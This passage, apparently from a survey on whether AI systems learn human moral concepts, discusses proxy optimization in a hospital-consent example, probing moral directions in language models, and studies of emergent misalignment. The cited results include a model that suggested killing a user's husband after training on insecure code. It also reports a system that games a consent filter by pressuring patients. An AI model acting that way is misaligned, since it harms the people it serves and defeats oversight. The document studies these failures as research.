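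A system might predict human judgments without using human concepts at all. In one thought experiment, a system models everything, including a moral philosopher, with quantum fields. It is trained to match the philosopher's judgments and does so perfectly. Later it has to act in situations that no philosopher has judged, and it extends its calculations in some way that made no difference during training. Because "the philosopher's opinion" was never a basic object in its model, the extension might have nothing to do with what the philosopher would think.

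No real system has nearly enough computing power for this, and Wentworth's reason for expecting summaries is that capacity is limited. A text predictor is also constantly trained to turn whatever it represents into human opinions. And a system whose concepts had nothing in common with human ones could not learn from human textbooks, so it would have to rediscover science by itself. The thought experiment is still useful because it separates matching people's judgments from representing the reasons for them, and training rewards only the first.

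Another limitation is that a good predictor represents the values of many different people. To predict both the priest and the divorced couple, a model needs two concepts of marriage and must represent who uses which. It must also represent both what people say they value and what their behaviour suggests they value, because both affect what they write. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a model of people should also include what they would value if they thought more carefully, just as a teacher who knows the right answer is better at predicting students' mistakes. The commenter may be right, but a model that represents all these versions of people's values still has to use one of them when someone tells it to respect a patient's wishes.

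### What the theory has not proved

Chan and colleagues also identify gaps in the mathematics behind the hypothesis. One criticism is that the theorems available at the time mostly dealt with infinite limits. Wentworth and Lorell's later work on natural latents answers this by allowing for small errors. Other criticisms still apply, and several matter more for the concept of human values than for the concept of a tree.

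One gap is that no theorem showed that training leads learners to use natural abstractions. The theorem on natural latents doesn't fill this gap, because the argument that learners will use natural latents is still informal. Chan and colleagues also worried that no major experiments had followed almost two years after Wentworth announced a plan to test the hypothesis. The experiments described in earlier sections have since tested convergence in many ways, but mostly on objects and facts.

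Like natural latents, the definitions also depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both near position +1 or both near −1. Either particle's position shows which side both are on, so this information is redundant and could count as an abstraction. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre shows the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replies that influences in the universe travel locally, which strongly favours some divisions over others. His reply is plausible for particles and gears, but it gives less guidance on how to divide a conversation between a doctor and a patient into variables.

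Third, the results do not account for how a system stores information, and neither do natural latents. An encrypted message and the original contain the same information, but without the key, recovering one from the other could take impractically long. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and made the problem a focus of his work. If a system stored information about consent in such a form, neither its developers nor its own later layers could easily use it.

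The theory also doesn't show that natural abstractions are separate from one another. A gear has a speed of rotation $v$ and a temperature $T$, and each can be estimated from any small patch of the gear. So can any mixture $av + bT$, where $a$ and $b$ are numbers. People find speed and temperature natural and the mixtures pointless, but the mathematics that Chan and colleagues reviewed doesn't rule the mixtures out. With values, the mixtures are not obviously pointless. One concept of consent might give equal weight to what patients understand and how willing they are, and another might give more weight to understanding. If there is a continuous range of such concepts, different learners could easily end up with slightly different ones.

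### Near agreement under strong optimization

Whether a slight difference matters depends on how a system uses the concept. Suppose that consent requires both understanding $u$ and willingness $w$, and is only as good as the weaker of the two. The intended score is $V$, but the system has learned the average, $P$:

$$V = \min(u, w), \qquad P = \frac{u + w}{2}$$

The scores differ by half the gap between $u$ and $w$. In ordinary conversations with doctors, patients usually become more willing as they understand the operation better. If $u$ and $w$ never differ by more than one point, the two scores never differ by more than half a point, and a test on thousands of ordinary patients would show almost perfect agreement.

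Now let the system decide how staff spend their time with each patient, with the aim of making $P$ as high as possible. Both scores start at zero. Raising understanding by a point takes four minutes of explanation, while raising willingness by a point takes one minute of reassurance or pressure. The system therefore spends all the time on willingness:

| Minutes available | $P$ reached | $V$ reached | Highest possible $V$ |
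|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

As the system controls more time, its own score rises but it gives up more valid consent, because the proxy includes both parts of consent and lets one make up for the other. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's fragility argument.

Strong optimization does not always have this effect. Suppose a proxy and the intended score are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. If a system picks the option with the highest proxy score out of a million, its choice will on average be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 4.4 on the intended score, which is still excellent. The trouble in the hospital arises because the system can create cases in which $u$ and $w$ no longer correlate. We can't tell from a high correlation on ordinary cases whether a system can do this.

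Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, argues that safety may not require concepts that remain accurate when maximized. He compares recognizing pictures of cats with creating the most cat-like picture possible. A classifier can recognize cats well even if its concept of a cat is somewhat strange, but creating the most cat-like picture pushes that concept to its extremes. Carlsmith thinks a safe system should use its concept of honesty mostly to recognize and reject dishonest actions. He imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. This system could still reject the dangerous options, much as two honest people with slightly different ideas of honesty would both refuse to commit fraud.

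In the example, the hospital could use $P$ as a filter and allow an operation only if $P$ is at least 5. If the system doesn't influence patients' scores, the filter makes a mistake only when the average reaches 5 but the weaker score doesn't, as with scores of 4.8 and 5.6. But a system that also earns reward for finished operations has an incentive to get patients past the filter as quickly as possible. Ten minutes of pressure brings $P$ to 5 without any understanding, while bringing both scores to 5 takes 25 minutes. So a filter is much safer when the system only judges cases than when it can also influence them. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor" because a system barred from one harmful route to its goal looks for another that the rule doesn't cover.

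Yudkowsky now gives less weight to the possibility that a system will have all of human values except one or two. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he considers current training too crude to produce such a system. He worries more that a system will learn a version of some human values that is roughly right on its training data, but that the outcomes scoring highest by that version will be far from what anyone intended.

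### Knowing a concept and caring about it

A system could have a perfect concept of consent and still not respect consent. Carlsmith recalls a phrase from the alignment debate, "the genie knows but doesn't care". A genie might understand exactly what its master meant by a wish and still grant something else.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that learning human concepts early makes it more likely that they will shape a system's goals. Natural selection could not have made people care about genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept until recently. A language model learns what honesty and harm mean during pretraining, before developers begin to reward it for being honest or harmless, so the reward can act on concepts the model already has. He also cites how easily fairly basic training has produced helpful behaviour that carries over to new situations. He still finds it plausible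 that the motives of current systems would look alien to anyone who fully understood them.

The argument from timing makes human-like goals more likely, but it can't show which of the concepts a system learns will become its goals. Language models also learn about flattery, revenge and the number of countries in the world, and hardly anyone who knows that number wants to maximize it. Wentworth's estimates reflect the same difficulty. He gave a 70% chance that human values have a simple representation in the system, but only a 10–20% chance that training would make that representation the system's goal. Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether training can reliably direct a system at any chosen goal, but Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect current training to do that either.

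A good concept of consent can even help a system pursue the wrong goal. The hospital's system can warn the staff if it can predict how a court would rule on a signature given under sedation. But if its goal is to keep the operating theatre full, it can use the same knowledge to work out which patients are unlikely to complain.

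## What has been found of moral concepts inside language models

Researchers can now test the claim that a model must represent what people value to predict human writing well. They can search language models for moral concepts with much the same tools they use to find concepts of countries or animals. Most of this research concerns concepts broader than consent, such as care and fairness.

### Five moral concerns

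According to moral foundations theory, an influential account in psychology, people's moral judgments draw on several partly separate concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five concerns in 14 language models from four families. The 14 are the base and post-trained versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

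They used about 200 short scenarios for each concern, plus a set in which someone merely breaks a social convention. To find the direction for care at one layer, they recorded the model's vector at the last token of each scenario and computed

$$v_{\text{care}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j$$

where $A$ is the set of care scenarios and $B$ is a contrast set, either scenarios about the other concerns or breaches of convention. They then scaled $v_{\text{care}}$ to length 1 and scored new texts by their projection onto it.

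The test used Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, but the models received only the text. For each combination of the seven base models and five concerns, the researchers took the layer with the clearest separation. They then measured how many standard deviations the labelled posts' scores lay from a baseline for social conventions. All 35 gaps were significant, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the largest median gap (0.39) and loyalty the smallest (0.24).

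These gaps are modest. If both sets of scores were bell-shaped with the same spread, a random labelled post would score higher than a random baseline post about 61% of the time with a gap of 0.39, and about 69% of the time with the largest gap. Picking the best layer also makes the gaps look larger. Still, the directions separate the posts to some degree, which is notable because the directions came from tidy scenarios and the posts are messy.

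Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the view that morality consists of several concerns and does not reduce to harm. But some of that separation comes from the formula. If each concern is contrasted with the other four, weighted equally, the subtraction removes whatever all five share, and the five directions sum to zero before scaling, so they have to point different ways. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) cites earlier work by the same author in which the five concerns were positively correlated, with an average cosine of roughly 0.25. That work found no sign of the split the theory predicts between care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other.

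A cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so the concerns can be distinct and still share something. The shared part could be a general concept of wrongdoing or just an indication that a text is about morality, which would also apply to a description of kindness.

### What training contributes

The base models already have directions for all five concerns, so post-training isn't needed to create them. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a related set of moral directions through the training of OLMo-3, whose developers released many intermediate versions. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their form at the end of pretraining, and this later rose to 0.999. The first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, rotated them by about 40 degrees. Later stages, including reward training, hardly moved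 them. A linear probe could tell moral from neutral text perfectly in every version, even the earliest, which suggests this distinction was very easy.

Yu and colleagues found that post-training affects model families differently. In the smaller Llama model, the gap for care grew by 0.35, and in Mistral the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25. In the smallest Qwen model, all five gaps shrank by 0.09 to 0.34. These comparisons use the layer that was best in the base model, so a smaller gap could also mean that the concern is now clearer at another layer. The results fit the earlier conclusion that post-training mostly reweights what a model already represents.

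These results don't show whether the objective or the data produced the moral directions, because all 14 models learned to predict the next word of human text. The same directions might form in a network trained on that text to match paraphrases, and they might not form in a next-word predictor trained on text without any moral discussion. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that language models will have value-relevant concepts than that most capable learners will.

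### Changing answers by adding a direction

To test whether the directions affect what a model does, Yu and colleagues added $\alpha$ times each direction to the model's vector while the model answered a standard questionnaire about moral views. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers gave more weight to the concern when $\alpha$ was positive and less when it was negative, almost in proportion to $\alpha$. Post-training made the smaller Llama model and Mistral easier to steer this way, and made all the Qwen models roughly two to four times harder to steer.

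The researchers also broke the directions down into features using sparse autoencoders, which work like the crosscoders described earlier but on one model at a time. Some of the features closest to the care direction in one Llama model responded to physical suffering, and others to emotional distress. Steering with the ten closest features worked at least as well as steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 tests. Steering also shifted answers to a different values questionnaire and to a question about political ideology, in ways psychologists would expect from people.

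So later layers do use this information. But agreeing more strongly with statements about compassion is very different from deciding a hard case, and a direction that represented only the topic of care might also increase that agreement. The study doesn't test where a model draws the line between care and its absence, which is what matters for the hospital.

### The same kind of dilemma in six languages

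If a model has one stable moral concept, it should apply it in much the same way in every language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish and asked whether an action was permissible. The models' judgments varied substantially between languages.

This could be a good sign if the models are adapting to the people they are talking to, since communities disagree about morality. One of the datasets can be used to check this, because speakers of each language judged the dilemmas. A model that adapted well would match Hindi speakers in Hindi about as closely as English speakers in English. On a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a dataset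 labeled by Chinese annotators, the models did best in Russian, and they did better in English than in Chinese.

The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second language model classify the best-performing model's reasoning, which was mainly utilitarian (judging actions by their consequences) in five of the six languages. In Hindi, the reasoning leaned more on duties. Verbatim overlap with the training data was only about 3% across more than 26,000 responses.

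Farid and colleagues conclude that models apply shared moral abstractions whichever language they use. That seems plausible, though a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. A wrong verdict in Hindi also doesn't prove that the model's concept differs in that language, because the model may understand Hindi less well. Its Hindi explanations were also shorter. Either way, two patients with equivalent notes could get different decisions from the hospital's system because one set of notes was in Hindi. A model may have a general concept and still apply it inconsistently.

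### From insecure code to dangerous advice

Some evidence for a general concept of bad conduct comes from training a model to write insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extend a finding they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. When a user said she was tired of her husband, for example, it suggested having him killed. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. For the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

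Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on anything that post-training adds.

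A security hole and advice to commit murder have almost nothing in common except that both are bad things to give someone who asked for help. If training on one makes the other more likely, the model presumably represents something that connects them. That could be a concept of bad conduct or something narrower.

One candidate is a persona, a representation of the kind of character who would write a given text. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for one in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the model's internal vectors in the two cases lay in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. When Nadaf blocked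 these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing.

This is strong evidence that the shared directions matter, though only in one model. Besides removing the spread, the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Some of the overlap could also come from using similar prompts in every subject, since prompts that varied the speaker's style produced directions that overlapped even more.

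Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a single evil persona as the explanation for emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training examples in the model's representation space. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training examples got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, though they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which smooths out a lot of noise. Telling a model to be evil did not reliably produce this pattern. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

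They also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in different fine-tuned models. The directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 4% to 15%. If both kinds of training had strengthened a single concept of bad conduct, the removal should have lowered the rate.

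Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's vectors before narrow fine-tuning predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. This fits both accounts, because in both the spread follows structure the model already had. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the phenomenon itself. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this effect turned out to depend largely on how long the training responses were.

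### One kind of misconduct or several

A single concept of bad conduct would make different kinds of misconduct rise and fall together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this by fine-tuning eight models on 13 datasets and measuring eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. For each behaviour they computed

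$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the rates of misconduct before and after. A rise from 50% to 75% therefore counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase.

Scores on the usual eight questions correlated strongly with how much a model had changed overall (rank correlation 0.84), but they were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, deception rose by 0.425 on average, but none of the other seven behaviours rose by more than 0.07.

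Susceptibility also varied between models, from an average shift of 0.565 in one to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The second figure may be misleading because the fine-tuning method changed only some parts of that model, which has an unusual design. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment unresolved because the rival explanations are based on different models and datasets.

Together, the experiments suggest that many kinds of bad conduct share a common component inside the model, along with much that is specific to each kind. A model could therefore have a fairly general concept of harming people and a separate, weaker concept of deceiving them. Training the hospital's system not to hurt patients might then do little to stop it from misleading them about an operation.

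### Training on one ethical outlook

Narrow training can also make a model behave better more broadly. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a 7-billion-weight model that they had trained only to be helpful. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They wrote four short constitutions. Three represented major ethical theories, which judge actions by consequences, duties or virtues, and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. A larger model revised unsafe answers to fit each constitution, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on the revised answers.

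In the narrow version, all 500 safety examples came from a single area, either harassment or illegal acts. The researchers removed examples that overlapped with an area they kept for testing, such as misinformation. The narrowly trained models became much safer, both overall and in the areas kept for testing. Even the worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

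A model could achieve this by learning to refuse more often, without any general concept of good conduct. So Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Models trained on the consequentialist constitution agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with duty-based ones, and the duty-based constitution had the opposite effect. These shifts appeared even when the training covered only one area of safety. The subordinate models were less consistent, and the virtue results are hard to interpret because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics.

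The narrow training therefore seems to have strengthened particular outlooks, not just a general tendency to be good. Alternatively, the models may have only picked up the vocabulary of duties or consequences from the revised answers. Endorsing a statement about duty also doesn't show that a model would act on it. But if the training did strengthen particular outlooks, the ethical outlook that developers choose could affect how a system treats cases that no training example covered. For example, a consequentialist system might accept a sedated patient's signature if the operation was likely to help, while a duty-based one might not.

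### Whether human-like similarities help a learner acquire values

A system that lacks a value may still learn it quickly if it already groups actions as people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with a learner that estimates the value of a new action from its similarity to actions people have already rated. The estimate is

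$$\hat{y} = k_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where $y$ holds the known ratings, $K$ the similarities among the rated actions, and $k_*$ the similarities between the new action and the rated ones.

Suppose the hospital's system has been given people's ratings of two cases: +40 for operating on a patient who signed freely and −40 for operating on one who did not sign. Each case has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. If operating on a patient who signed under sedation has a similarity of 0.2 to the first case and 0.7 to the second, its estimated rating is $0.2 \times 40 - 0.7 \times 40 = -20$. If the system swaps the two similarities, it estimates +20 from the same feedback and books the operation.

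In the experiment, people rated 50 actions for morality and judged how similar the actions were. The learner took its similarities from one of a range of language models. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose among ten actions and received a slightly noisy human rating as its reward. It trained on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Learners whose similarities were closer to people's earned higher ratings and chose fewer immoral actions, both while learning and afterwards. The results were much the same for most of ten separate qualities, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions.

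When Wynn and colleagues instead rewarded the learner for the number of letters and other characters in an action's description, human-like similarities were not the best choice. So these similarities help with human values in particular, not with every task. But the language models differed in many other ways, and the better ones might have helped the learner for other reasons. In a simulation that changed only the similarities, making them less accurate did harm the learner. This is not surprising, because the accurate similarities came directly from the moral scores the learner had to predict.

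Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations "helpful (although not sufficient)", which seems about right. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the actions all came from one category of moral scenarios. The experiment also tested only systems whose reward was approval, measuring how well they learned to predict it.

### Moral information that refusals leave unused

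A language model can contain moral information that has little influence on some of its decisions. Reblitz-Richardson compared how OLMo-3 uses such information to judge whether something is wrong and to decide whether to refuse a request. In 42 pairs of similar requests with opposite moral verdicts, swapping the model's internal activity between the two requests changed both its judgment and its tendency to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped only the moral directions and measured how much of each change remained.

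For moral judgments, the share rose from 46% with three directions to 66% with 16. For refusals, it was 27% with three and 24% with 16. Refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow cue of harm and on much outside the moral directions, while judgments draw on far more of the moral information. The sample was small, and the overall difference between judgments and refusals was not statistically certain. OLMo-3 also seldom refuses even harmful requests, so it is not ideal for studying refusals.

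The pattern does not hold in every model family. In a Llama model, refusals drew on the moral directions about as much as judgments did (85% and 79%). The result for a Qwen model was inconclusive. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS seemed to rely on the narrow cue, but the evidence is only correlational. These models differ in size, training and design, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

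This makes the gap between knowing and caring more concrete. If a doctor asks the hospital's system whether a signature given under sedation is valid, it might correctly answer no. But if it decides whether to object to a booking mainly by looking for signs of physical harm, it could still book a patient who signed under sedation, because a routine operation that is likely to help shows no such signs.
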